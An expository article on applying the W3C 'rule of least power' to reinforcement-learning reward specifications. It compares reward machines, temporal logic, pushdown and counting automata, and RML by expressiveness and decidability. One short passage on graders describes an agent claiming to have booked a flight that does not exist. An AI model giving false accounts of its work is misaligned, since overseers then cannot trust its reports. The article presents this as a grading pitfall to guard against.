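# The principle of least power applied to reward and environment specification

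## The rule of least power and the parts of a reward specification

The rule of least power is to use the least powerful computer language suitable for the purpose. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Noah Mendelsohn, then at IBM, wrote it down for people who publish on the Web. They reasoned that weaker languages are easier to analyse. Software can sort, index or check a plain table of prices, but it can do far less with a script that draws the same table when somebody opens the page.

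Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, involves a similar choice. An agent (the system under training) acts, software scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Someone has to write the reward specification, which determines which reward the agent receives for which behaviour. People write these specifications in everything from small state diagrams to ordinary Python. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) name imprecise reward definitions as a source of unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. If some languages make such errors easier to find, designers have a reason to prefer them.

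### The W3C finding

The idea first appeared in *Principles of Design* (Berners-Lee, 1998), a page of personal notes. Berners-Lee described a "Principle of Least Power" there and used his own work on HTML, the language of web pages, as the example. He had kept HTML from being a programming language because he wanted different programs to do different things with it. The page is dated 1998, but the revision log he posted in 2005 begins only in September 1999, and the passage is already there on the first day. The log is preserved in Halpin's reply, *Re: Initial Draft Finding on Principle of Least Power* (2005).

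In December 2005 Mendelsohn (2005) reworked the notes into a draft for the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the Web's standards body. The group approved the text on 14 February 2006. The published version, *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), is dated 23 February, and the group's co-chair announced it on 6 March (Quint, 2006). The document states a principle, "Powerful languages inhibit information reuse," and a rule, which is to choose the "least powerful language suitable for expressing information, constraints or programs" on the Web. Mendelsohn had tried wording the principle more positively, to say that less powerful languages promote reuse, but he explained in *New Least Power Draft* (2006) that he dropped this version partly because it raised the question "less powerful than what?"

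The argument starts from computability. Languages range in power from purely descriptive formats such as HTML, through limited logics such as regular expressions (patterns for matching text), to Turing-complete languages such as Java and C, which can express any computation a computer can perform. In general, nobody can work out what a program in a Turing-complete language will do without running it, and often nobody can tell beforehand whether it will ever produce a result. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops (the halting problem). Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn limited the claim to arbitrary programs, since anyone can see what a program that prints "2+2" will do.

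If a language is weak, by contrast, a reader can know something about everything written in it. Dan Connolly of the W3C gave an example in *RE: Principle of Least Power* (2006). A regular language is one that a regular expression can describe. If a specification guarantees that a language is regular, a reader knows, without evaluating any expressions, that the language cannot distinguish balanced parentheses from unbalanced ones.

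Data published in a less powerful language is also easier to reuse. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn compare two ways of publishing weather data. If the publisher uses RDF, a simple format for stating facts, other people's programs can tabulate, average or plot the data, or combine it with other information. If the publisher uses a Java applet, a search engine cannot detect that the page is about the weather. They also note that a bug-free processor for regular expressions avoids many of the security hazards of the general runtime of a language like C++, and that reviewers can more easily find the security problems that programs in simple languages do have.

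### Caveats and objections

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn qualified these claims heavily. They did not try to define power rigorously or claim that all power obstructs analysis, and they noted that awkward syntax or needless machinery, such as thread management around a simple calculation, can obstruct it too. They allowed that a powerful language may be the better choice if it is the standard one or if people use it in simple idioms, and they described families of languages with weaker and stronger members. They also warned that a language can be too limited, and that clumsy attempts to work around its limits can cause "complexity and lack of clarity".

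The rule's scope is also narrow. When a member of an XML mailing list paraphrased it as advice to implement anything in the least powerful way, Mendelsohn (2012) called the paraphrase "way too strong". The finding was only that powerful languages often have drawbacks for publishing on the Web. Applying the rule to rewards therefore extends it and needs separate support.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) provides some of that support. Toro Icarte and Klassen observe that reinforcement learning methods usually treat the reward function as a black box, although in most applications a user had to program it. They argue that a learning algorithm with access to the code can use its structure to learn from fewer samples. This is an argument from reuse, with the learning algorithm in place of the search engine. The analogy is looser in another respect. Halpin (2006) defended the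 rule on the ground that a publisher on an open system never knows how much readers will need, and so should choose languages whose properties are known in advance, whereas the team that writes a reward usually knows most of its readers.

The W3C's mailing lists and minutes also contain objections to the rule. Connolly's minutes of the meeting that approved it, *TAG Weekly 14 Feb 2006*, record that Henry Thompson, a member of the group, did not see why Turing-completeness was bad. Thompson wrote that Prolog is Turing-complete and "dead easy to analyze", and that SQL, the database language, has probably been analysed more than almost any other. Somebody answered that the analysis of SQL deals with precisely the parts that are not Turing-complete. Connolly argued that most other things one would like to know about a program also run into the halting problem. Thompson recorded "some discomfort"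 but went along with the approval.

Both sides had a point, and it also applies to rewards. A Python reward that only compares two numbers is as easy to read as any formula. But a weak language guarantees that every reward keeps to the simple idiom, which a reviewer of Python rewards has to check program by program.

Len Bullard, a software engineer at Intergraph, questioned the ranking of languages by asking whether C is less powerful than C++, or Lisp than Prolog. Connolly (2006) replied that they are all Turing-complete and equally expressive, which leaves a programmer without guidance in choosing among them. Halpin thought computability was the wrong measure. He noted, in an exchange reproduced by Mendelsohn (2006), that Haskell and C++ have equal computing power, but Haskell's type system gives a reader more information before the program runs. The AI researcher Pat Hayes agreed that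 degree of computability "doesn't seem like the right way to say it" and suspected that the idea needed new foundations (Hayes, 2006). Klyne (2005) admitted to always having felt that the principle was right without understanding how to apply it. Bullard (2006) wrote that the rule belonged to politeness in communication, not to the computer science of building web applications.

The most practical complaint came from Roger Cutler of Chevron, whose message Mendelsohn answered in *Re: Rule of Least Power* (2006). Cutler had tried to get colleagues to use declarative languages, which state what should hold but not how to achieve it. Few adopted them because the learning curve was too steep. Projects also tended to grow, and then "you either start using some extremely obscure constructions" or redo the work in a full programming language. Cutler had given up on the rule. Mendelsohn replied with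 the example of a company that builds static pages entirely in JavaScript and so hides them from search engines. He called the example somewhat contrived, and it did not address the problem of growth. Cutler's complaint reflects one person's experience at one company, but the finding itself had warned about this failure.

### States, rewards, labels and graders

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It also has a reward function r(s, a, s′), which outputs a number for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones discounted by a factor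 γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

A reward of the form r(s, a, s′) is a Markov reward, because it depends only on the current step. Many natural instructions do not fit that form. For example, "Bring the coffee to the desk without having spilled any" concerns what happened earlier, so the reward must depend on history unless the state records the spill. The reward function in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) therefore takes a whole sequence of states and actions as its input.

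Raw states are often coordinates, pixels or memory contents, which are awkward to write rewards about. Many reward languages therefore refer to named events such as "coffee" or "desk", and a separate piece of code, the labelling function, turns each step into the set of events that occurred in it. The reward is then a function of the sequence of labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* states that this works only if the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the task. If the labelling function has no label for spilled coffee, no specification built on its labels can penalise a spill, however powerful the language.

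A W3C technique called GRDDL uses a comparable arrangement. It runs a program, often written in the Turing-complete language XSLT, to translate web pages into simple RDF data. In *Re: GRDDL (and the rule of least power)* (2008), Henri Sivonen argued that this broke the rule. Connolly replied that XSLT expressed only the translation, not the data.

The reward is one part of an environment specification, which fixes the starting state, the dynamics, the available actions or tools, and the grader. Theorists already treat some of these parts separately. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) includes a distribution over starting states in its definition of the decision process, and calls what remains once the reward is removed the "MDP model". *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar division for language agents: what an agent should optimise,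 what it perceives, how it can act and what counts as success. It traces many failures to instructions that do not map precisely onto those parts.

For an agent that repairs software, the starting state might be a code repository with a bug in it. The dynamics are how the operating system responds to commands, and the tools are a shell and a text editor. The grader, also called a verifier, scores the finished attempt, perhaps by running tests. In a January 2026 engineering post, the AI company Anthropic defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and notes that one task can have several. It also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. A grader that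 read only this closing message would reward the false claim, but it would catch the error if it queried the reservations database.

### Three meanings of power

"Power" can mean at least three things when people apply the rule to a reward. It can refer to which reward functions the language can express (expressiveness), how short a specification is (compactness), or what the evaluating code can read and change while it runs (authority).

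Expressiveness is the sense closest to the W3C argument. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each left or right, and the designer accepts any policy that moves the same way twice. The state records which move is due but not what the agent did before. A Markov reward then pays some amount for the first move and some amount for the second:

- left–left earns a₁ + a₂, and right–right earns b₁ + b₂;
- left–right earns a₁ + b₂, and right–left earns b₁ + a₂.

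The total reward of the two acceptable policies is a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and the two unacceptable ones have the same total. So no choice of numbers can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only rescales the rewards for the second move. A reward that can also depend on the previous step can rank them correctly.

This toy case fits the usual definition, given in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), that a reward function expresses a division of policies into good and bad when every good policy has a strictly higher value from the starting state than every bad one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that, for each of three ways of stating a task, no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments. It also provides efficient algorithms that find such a reward when one exists and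 report when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of tasks: those with several objectives, those where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Compactness matters because most training runs limit the length of an episode. Suppose each step produces one of two labels and an episode lasts exactly H steps. There are then 2^H possible label sequences, and a table with one row for each can state any reward over them. For H = 20 the table has about a million rows, and for H = 100 about 10³⁰. A time limit therefore removes much of the theoretical difference in expressiveness between languages, but nobody can write or check the larger table. A time limit also restricts stronger languages, such as those with counters. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) bounds each counter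 by the maximum episode length times the largest amount that a single step can add.

Authority has little to do with either. Roy Fielding, one of the architects of the Web, complained in *Re: Principle of Least Power* (2005) that people would confuse the name "least power" with similar ones. He considered the principle of least authority the closest relative. It holds that a component should have no more rights than its job requires. A Turing-complete reward program that runs in a sealed process and receives only a copy of the final state is very expressive but has almost no authority. A one-line specification that passes the agent's output to a shell command may express very little and still be able to delete files. The W3C's argument about reuse mainly concerns expressiveness. Its remark about secure runtimes is largely about authority, which a designer can also limit in other ways.

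Current practice does not always firmly limit what a reward function can access. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model writes reward functions as Python code, and the prompt tells it that the code's inputs must contain only attributes of the given environment class. Python would still let the function open a file or a network connection, and only a sandbox or a check on the finished code would stop it.

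### The A-B-C counting task

A small task from LetterEnv, a grid world that Bester and colleagues built, illustrates the differences between reward languages. Certain cells carry letters, and the agent moves up, down, left or right. For the task, the agent must visit A until B appears, then visit C as many times as it visited A.

The letter B replaces A in the same cell, at a moment the agent cannot predict. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each visit to A has a one-half chance of turning the cell into B. The agent therefore makes two visits to A on average, but about one episode in a thousand needs more than ten, and only the episode's time limit caps the number.

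The labelling function is simple here, since it only outputs which letter, if any, the agent has just reached. Suppose it outputs A three times and then B. The agent must now visit C exactly three times. As Bester and colleagues point out, the agent at B can observe its position and the letter there, but not the sequence of letters that came before, so a reward that depends only on the current step cannot distinguish an agent that must visit C three times from one that must visit it seven times.

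## Reward languages, from single-step rewards to full programs

The reward in the A-B-C task depends on how often the agent has visited A, so it needs a language whose specifications can store information between steps. The main reward languages differ in how much a specification can store: nothing, one of finitely many states, a stack of symbols, a few counters, or any data at all. Temporal logic is harder to classify this way because its formulas describe whole sequences of events rather than a memory that changes step by step.

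### Markov rewards

A Markov reward r(s, a, s′) keeps no memory of earlier steps. It is enough for a task like "reach the office", where the designer can assign a reward of 1 to any step that ends there.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, set out what lies beyond it. In their thought experiment a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through reward. Alice can state the task in three ways:

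- as a set of acceptable policies;
- as a partial ordering of policies, with some great, some good, some bad, and no opinion on the rest;
- as a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This form suits a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

As noted earlier, each form includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. Abel and colleagues illustrate two sources of failure. The first is almost a technicality, since no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The second is an exclusive or. There are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the policies that take a different action in each state. This fails for the same reason as the left–right example.

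To see whether such cases are rare, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived examples, but designers cannot use these figures to estimate how often they will encounter it, because the tasks people want are not random sets of policies.

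### Reward machines

A reward machine adds a finite set of states of its own. Toro Icarte and Klassen define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts;
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task;
- δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the labelling function outputs the set of events σ;
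- δᵣ(u) gives the reward function for the current step. In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is just a number.

Their running example is an office in which a robot must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀, which stands for "no coffee yet". The event "coffee" moves it to u₁, and the event "office" moves it from u₁ to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task from either state and gives no reward. A Markov reward over the robot's position cannot express this task, because stepping into the office is the same change in position with or without coffee.

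Standard learning algorithms still assume a Markov reward. The designer can supply one by running the machine beside the environment and treating the pair ⟨s, u⟩ as the state. This is the product construction. While the machine is in a non-terminal state u, the product has these transition probabilities and rewards:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

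r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

Here L is the labelling function. The first line means that the environment moves as before, while the machine moves to the state determined by the events. The second means that the reward depends only on the current pair and step. In the office example, the step into the office earns a reward of 0 from ⟨s, u₀⟩ and 1 from ⟨s, u₁⟩. The reward depends on history when the state is s alone, but it is Markov in the product. Toro Icarte and Klassen observe that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task with its machine, so an algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, can run on the pairs unchanged. The product has a larger state space, however, since 100 positions and two machine states make 200 pairs.

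For this to work, the agent must observe u. Donnelly and colleagues tested this with a task monitor that serves as the machine. The agent had to visit four letters in a fixed order, so stepping onto C was progress after A and B but a failure at any other time. Over 1,000 training episodes, agents that could observe the monitor's state learned to complete the task consistently. Agents trained in RMLGym, an earlier framework that hides this state, did not learn it reliably. The first group also received extra rewards for partial progress, but a version without those rewards did about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from observing the state.

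Reward machines can distinguish only the histories that regular expressions can, so they cannot specify the A-B-C task. If a machine has k states, then among k + 1 different numbers of visits to A, at least two must leave it in the same state. The machine then treats those two cases identically, even though they require different numbers of visits to C. If the designer knows the maximum number of visits, the machine can have a separate state for each count, but no finite machine can cover every count.

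### Temporal logic on finite and infinite sequences

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) combines events with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The coffee task becomes "eventually (coffee and eventually office), and always not decoration". In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) lists other uses, including periodic tasks and sequences of conditional ones. To train an agent on a formula, most methods translate the formula into an automaton, build a product with the environment as above, and choose rewards for that product. Shao notes that it is unclear how to set the key parameters of the methods with optimality guarantees in practice.

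The meaning of a formula depends on whether the sequence ends. "Always eventually A" requires the agent to keep returning to A forever if the sequence is infinite, but only to be at A on the last step if it is finite, because that visit comes after every earlier step.

On finite sequences, LTL is weaker than a reward machine. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, describe it as equivalent to a first-order logic, whose statements can refer to individual steps in the sequence. Adding regular expressions gives linear dynamic logic, which is equivalent to a second-order logic that can also refer to sets of steps and covers all regular languages. For example, a two-state reward machine can reward the agent for finishing after an even number of switch presses, but no LTL formula can express this for every length of sequence. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear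 Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that the stronger logic requires essentially no extra computation, so a designer gains little here by choosing the less powerful language.

Infinite sequences require a different kind of automaton, such as a Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if reading it takes the automaton through certain marked transitions infinitely often. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, argue that ordinary reward machines, whose rewards are discounted, fail to capture some natural requirements on infinite sequences. In their example, a robot patrols four corner rooms, A to D, and a loose electrical wire blocks the passage between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which would open a shorter circuit, but the attempt has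 a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot.

Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each completed round. The safe round uses six passages and the short, risky one uses four. If each passage takes five steps and γ = 0.99, the safe strategy is worth about 2.9 and the risky one about 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, ignoring the time the repair takes. With these routes, no discount factor makes the safe strategy better. Under the LTL formula "always eventually complete another round", the safe strategy ranks higher because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.8 for the risky one.

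A large enough penalty for the damage would also steer the robot to the safe route, provided the labelling function reports the damage and the designer works out how large the penalty must be. Hahn and colleagues instead combine the two languages. In their omega-regular reward machines, passing through the marked transitions forever takes priority, and discounted reward decides among the strategies that do this equally well. They keep rewards because logic alone cannot express a mild preference, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

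### Stacks and counters

A pushdown reward machine has a stack, a memory in which only the top symbol is accessible. Varricchione and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. The new parts are the set Σ of input symbols that the labelling function can output, the set Γ of symbols that can go on the stack, and the symbol Z that is on the stack at the start. Each transition depends on the machine state, the input and the top of the stack, and it can replace the top symbol with a string of symbols.

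In their maze task, the agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by the same route. A short grammar describes the acceptable sequences:

S → P exit

P → up P down | down P up | left P right | right P left | treasure

The grammar pairs each move on the way in with its opposite on the way out. If the agent goes up, up and left to the treasure, it must then go right, down and down before it exits. Until the agent reaches the treasure, the machine pushes each move onto the stack. On the way out, the machine checks each move against the top symbol and removes that symbol if the two are opposites. A reward machine cannot do this for routes of every length. A single counter is not enough either, because it can store the length of the route but not the order of the moves.

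Pushdown reward machines cover the deterministic context-free languages, which include most forms of nesting, such as balanced brackets. They cannot check that three counts are equal, as in a task where the agent must visit A some number of times, then B equally often, then C equally often. The machine can add a symbol to its stack for each visit to A and remove one for each visit to B, but this empties the stack, so no count is left to check the visits to C against.

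Two counters can check whether A, B and C have been visited equally often. Each visit to A adds 1 to both counters, each visit to B subtracts 1 from the first, and each visit to C subtracts 1 from the second. Bester and colleagues define a counting reward automaton as a tuple ⟨U, F, Σ, Δ, δ, λ, u₀⟩. The transition function δ takes the machine state, the current events and, for each counter, a bit that shows whether it is zero. It returns the next state and a whole number to add to each counter. The function λ uses the same inputs to select a reward function from Δ. The A-B-C task needs only one counter and two non-terminal states. Each visit to A in u₀ adds 1, and the event B moves the machine to u₁, where each visit to C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches zero, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops.

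A one-counter machine is strictly weaker than a machine with a stack, but a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. A designer who adds a second counter to compare three numbers is therefore using a language that is formally as powerful as Python, which limits what anyone can decide automatically about the specification.

### Stored variables and ordinary programs

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) comes from runtime verification, the practice of checking running software against stated properties. An RML specification lists patterns for single events and combines them by sequence, choice, repetition, interleaving and if–else conditions. Patterns can contain variables. For example, "move(x, y)" matches any movement and stores its direction and distance, so a specification can require an agent that moves north to move south by the same distance next. After each event,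 the monitor returns one of four verdicts: true, false, currently true or currently false. The last two mean that later events could still change the result. The designer assigns a reward to each verdict.

Donnelly and colleagues show that RML can express everything a reward machine can, as well as counting tasks such as N visits to A followed by N visits to B. They leave its exact expressive power open. RML's clearest advantage over counting automata is that it can handle data. A counting automaton works with a finite list of events that either occur or do not, so it cannot accept an arbitrary number as input.

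Donnelly and colleagues tested this in a version of LetterEnv in which the cell A shows a number N between 1 and 10. The agent had to read the number, visit B and C, and then visit D exactly N times. They compared RML with counting automata that had events defined only for numbers up to 3. The automata failed for every larger N, while RML agents learned the task for all ten values. For values up to 3, RML agents learned faster than plain Q-learning on the counting automaton, but slower than a variant that also works out what each experience would have earned in other machine states. A designer could have avoided the failures above 3 by defining ten events instead of three, but no finite list of events can cover every possible N, as a variable can.

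Donnelly and colleagues also compared the size of specifications for a task with a threshold M. After visiting A N times and then B once, the agent must go to C if N is less than M, and to D otherwise. RML handles this for any M with a single comparison. They report that reward machines and counting automata both need a number of branches proportional to M, because a counting automaton can only test whether a counter is zero.

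This is right for reward machines, but it overstates how large counting automata need to be. Bester and colleagues' definition lets a transition add any integer to a counter, so the first visit to A can add M − 1 and each later visit can subtract 1 until the counter reaches zero. If the counter is zero when the agent arrives at B, N is at least M. One counter and a handful of transitions are therefore enough for every M. This removes the gap in size, though RML is still easier to read here.

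An ordinary program, at the far end of the range, can compute any computable function of the history. It is much more convenient than a two-counter automaton, but no more expressive for deciding which sequences of events deserve a reward. To simulate a program, the automaton has to encode all of the program's data in enormous numbers, which makes it impractical for writing rewards.

A program does express more than a counting automaton when the size of the reward matters. Each transition of a counting automaton uses one of finitely many reward functions, so the reward on a single transition cannot keep growing with the count. A program can give a reward of 1 for the first visit to A, 2 for the second, and so on without limit, in one line of code. It can also read raw states without a labelling function.

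### Why the languages do not form a line

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They found that these are much harder to rank by expressiveness than the languages described so far suggest, where only LTL falls slightly outside a single ordering. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

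Three of the paper's examples are enough to show that the formalisms can't be ranked in a single order of expressive power. The examples involve another formalism, limit-average reward, which scores a policy by its undiscounted average reward per step over an infinite run.

| Ranking to express | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL | Limit-average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving a state is best, and all policies with any chance of leaving tie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
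| One of two paths into the same endless loop is better | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three actions rank as best, middle and worst | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Limit-average reward cannot distinguish two paths that lead into the same loop, because the few steps before the loop contribute nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. LTL cannot rank three actions in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces one sequence and a formula is either true or false of it, which sorts the policies into at most two groups.

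The proof for the first row takes more work. The environment has two states, home and away. At home the agent can stay or leave, and once away it can never return. Let π_α be the policy that leaves with probability α at each step. The designer wants π₀, which never leaves, to rank strictly above all the others, and the others to tie.

The LTL formula "never away" produces this ranking. It holds with probability 1 under π₀ and with probability 0 under any other policy, because the agent is then certain to leave eventually, however small α is.

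Expected discounted reward cannot jump in this way. With finitely many states and actions, every reward has magnitude at most some constant c, so the rewards after the first T steps contribute at most cγᵀ/(1 − γ) in total, which is negligible for large T. For any fixed T, a small enough α makes the agent very unlikely to leave within the first T steps. The value of π_α therefore approaches that of π₀ as α shrinks to zero. If all the policies with positive α have the same value, π₀ must have that value too, so it cannot rank above them. The argument also covers reward machines, since a finite machine also has bounded rewards.

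For example, with a reward of 1 for each step that begins at home and γ = 0.9, π₀ is worth 10. A policy that leaves with probability 0.001 per step is worth about 9.91, and one that leaves with probability 0.01 is worth about 9.17. A small chance of leaving therefore lowers the discounted reward only slightly, but it makes the policy fail the formula completely.

Most designers would want a robot that wanders off after a thousand steps on average to rank above one that leaves at once. The result also depends on the infinite horizon. If an episode ends after H steps, "never away" holds with probability (1 − α)ᴴ, which changes smoothly with α. The table therefore does not contradict the earlier comparison, where a reward machine can recognise everything that an LTL formula can, because that comparison used finite sequences. The order of the two languages depends on whether the task ends and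 on how a policy's score is computed.

Even an arbitrary function of the whole history cannot express every objective. Suppose a designer wants the agent to succeed at least half the time and cares about nothing else. Let f₁ be the score for a successful run and f₀ the score for a failed one. A policy that succeeds with probability p has expected score pf₁ + (1 − p)f₀. For policies with p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 to tie, f₁ must equal f₀, but then a policy with p = 0.4 ties with them too. So no program that scores one run at a time can express this objective. Subramani and colleagues show that applying a threshold to the expected return of a Markov reward expresses it directly.

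They conclude that no formalism is both dominant in expressiveness and easy to optimise with current techniques, though they did not study in detail how hard each one is to optimise. They also considered only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, and the order of expressiveness can change when policies may use history. For example, one of their most expressive formalisms ranks policies by how often they make each transition. Reward machines are well below it in their comparison, yet a reward machine can distinguish two history-dependent policies that make every transition equally often.

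### When a language is sufficient

The rule of least power tells a designer to pick the least powerful suitable language, but there may be no single such language. Subramani and colleagues' version of the exclusive-or task shows this. The environment has two states, the agent alternates between them whatever it does, and the starting state is random. In each state the agent chooses action a or b, and the designer prefers the policies that choose a in one state and b in the other. A Markov reward cannot express the preference, but each of these can:

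- the LTL formula "always, b follows a and a follows b";
- a reward machine that stores the last action and pays 1 whenever the next one differs;
- a Markov reward of +1 or −1 per step, with a policy scored by the absolute value of its expected return. The signs make the two preferred policies earn either all positive or all negative rewards, while for the other two policies they cancel.

None of these three formalisms can express everything that either of the others can. Of the 17 formalisms compared, only the plain Markov reward is weaker than any of them, and it isn't sufficient. All three are therefore least powerful sufficient languages, and a designer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which one colleagues can read or the training software supports.

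Whether a language is sufficient depends on what the reward has to match. The least demanding requirement is to match a set of acceptable behaviours. The reward may only need to rank these above all others, or it may need to make them all optimal. Suppose an agent passes through two states, each offering actions 1 and 2, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that chooses action 2 twice. Abel and colleagues point out that a Markov reward can rank all three acceptable policies above the bad one. For example, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives them undiscounted totals of 2, 1 and 1, against 0 for the bad policy. But if all three must be optimal, the two actions must have the same reward in each state, which makes the bad policy optimal too.

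Ranking all policies requires more of a reward than making one policy the best. In the home-and-away example, a reward of 1 per step at home makes never leaving the best policy. A Markov reward is therefore enough for a designer who only wants that behaviour, but not for one who also needs all the other policies to tie. Subramani and colleagues chose orderings as their standard partly because training often fails to reach the best policy, and a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to give a useful training signal. But hardly anyone would ask for some of the orderings that separate the languages, including the home-and-away one.

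Matching exact reward values is the strictest standard. Doubling every reward leaves the ordering of policies unchanged, but it matters to a team that adds rewards from two specifications or wants to replace a Python reward without altering the training signal. A team that needs rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on for successive visits to A cannot replace its program with a counting automaton that gives a fixed reward on each transition. If the team only needs the agent to visit A as often as possible, a Markov reward of 1 per visit may be enough.

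## The case for the weakest language that suffices

Nobody appears to have cited the W3C rule to recommend a reward machine over a Python function when both could express a task. The case for the reward machine has to draw on older results about automata and on arguments made on other grounds, chiefly by Toro Icarte and Klassen, for making the structure of a reward visible. Subramani and colleagues come close to the rule when they ask for work on the trade-off between expressivity and tractability, but they do not recommend a language. Varricchione and colleagues come closer. They gave reward machines a stack, which they call a more modest addition than counters, partly because counters can enlarge the learning problem enough to slow training.

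The strongest argument for using the weakest language that suffices is that its guarantees hold for every specification written in it, including one edited in a hurry.

### Questions a computer can settle

Someone who edits or reviews a reward specification may want to know three things:

- Equivalence: do two specifications give the same rewards on every sequence of events? A team needs the answer after simplifying a specification that was meant to keep its meaning.
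- Inclusion: does every sequence that earns a reward under one specification also earn it under the other? This tells a team whether a new version is only stricter than the old one.
- Reachability: does any sequence earn a given reward at all?

A question is decidable if some procedure answers it correctly for every specification in the language. In the table, the reward for each transition is a fixed number, and running times are relative to the size of the automaton.

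| Language | Equivalence | Inclusion | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Decidable, polynomial time | Decidable, polynomial time | Decidable, linear time |
| LTL on infinite sequences, after translation into a deterministic automaton | Decidable, polynomial time | Decidable, polynomial time | Decidable, polynomial time |
| Pushdown reward machine, or counting reward automaton with one counter | Decidable, but with no practical time bound for stacks | Undecidable | Decidable, cubic time |
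| Counting reward automaton with two or more counters, or an ordinary program | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The underlying theorems are about automata that accept or reject a sequence. They also apply to rewards because a machine with finitely many reward values defines, for each value, the set of sequences whose last event earns it.

Hopcroft and Karp devised the polynomial-time equivalence test for finite automata, as *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (2024) recounts. The test needs deterministic automata, which have only one possible move for each event, and reward machines are deterministic by definition. For nondeterministic automata the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be much harder. For infinite sequences, *Polynomial time algorithms for inclusion and equivalence of deterministic omega acceptors* (2020) gives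 procedures that also return a counterexample when inclusion fails, in the form of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever. However, the time bounds depend on the size of the automaton, which can be far larger than the LTL formula it was translated from.

A stack makes equivalence much harder to check. Géraud Sénizergues won the Gödel Prize for proving that the problem is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata. *Bisimulation Equivalence of First-Order Grammars is ACKERMANN-Complete* (Jančar and Schmitz, 2019) reports that the best known upper bound on the time is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the input. The best known lower bound does not rule out a fast algorithm. A team that compares two pushdown reward machines therefore has no guarantee of an answer in reasonable time.

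Inclusion between two such machines is undecidable, unlike equivalence, as *Partially Ordered Automata and Piecewise Testability* (2019) points out. This is because two specifications can split a hard check between them. A run of a program with two counters can be written as a sequence of events such as "add 1 to the first counter" and "the second counter is zero". One specification rewards the sequences that follow the program until it halts and are right about the first counter. The other rewards every sequence that is wrong about the second counter somewhere. Each specification needs only one counter. The second rewards everything the first does exactly when the program never halts, because a correct run that halts would be rewarded only by the first. A procedure for inclusion would therefore solve the halting problem, since two counters are enough to simulate any program.

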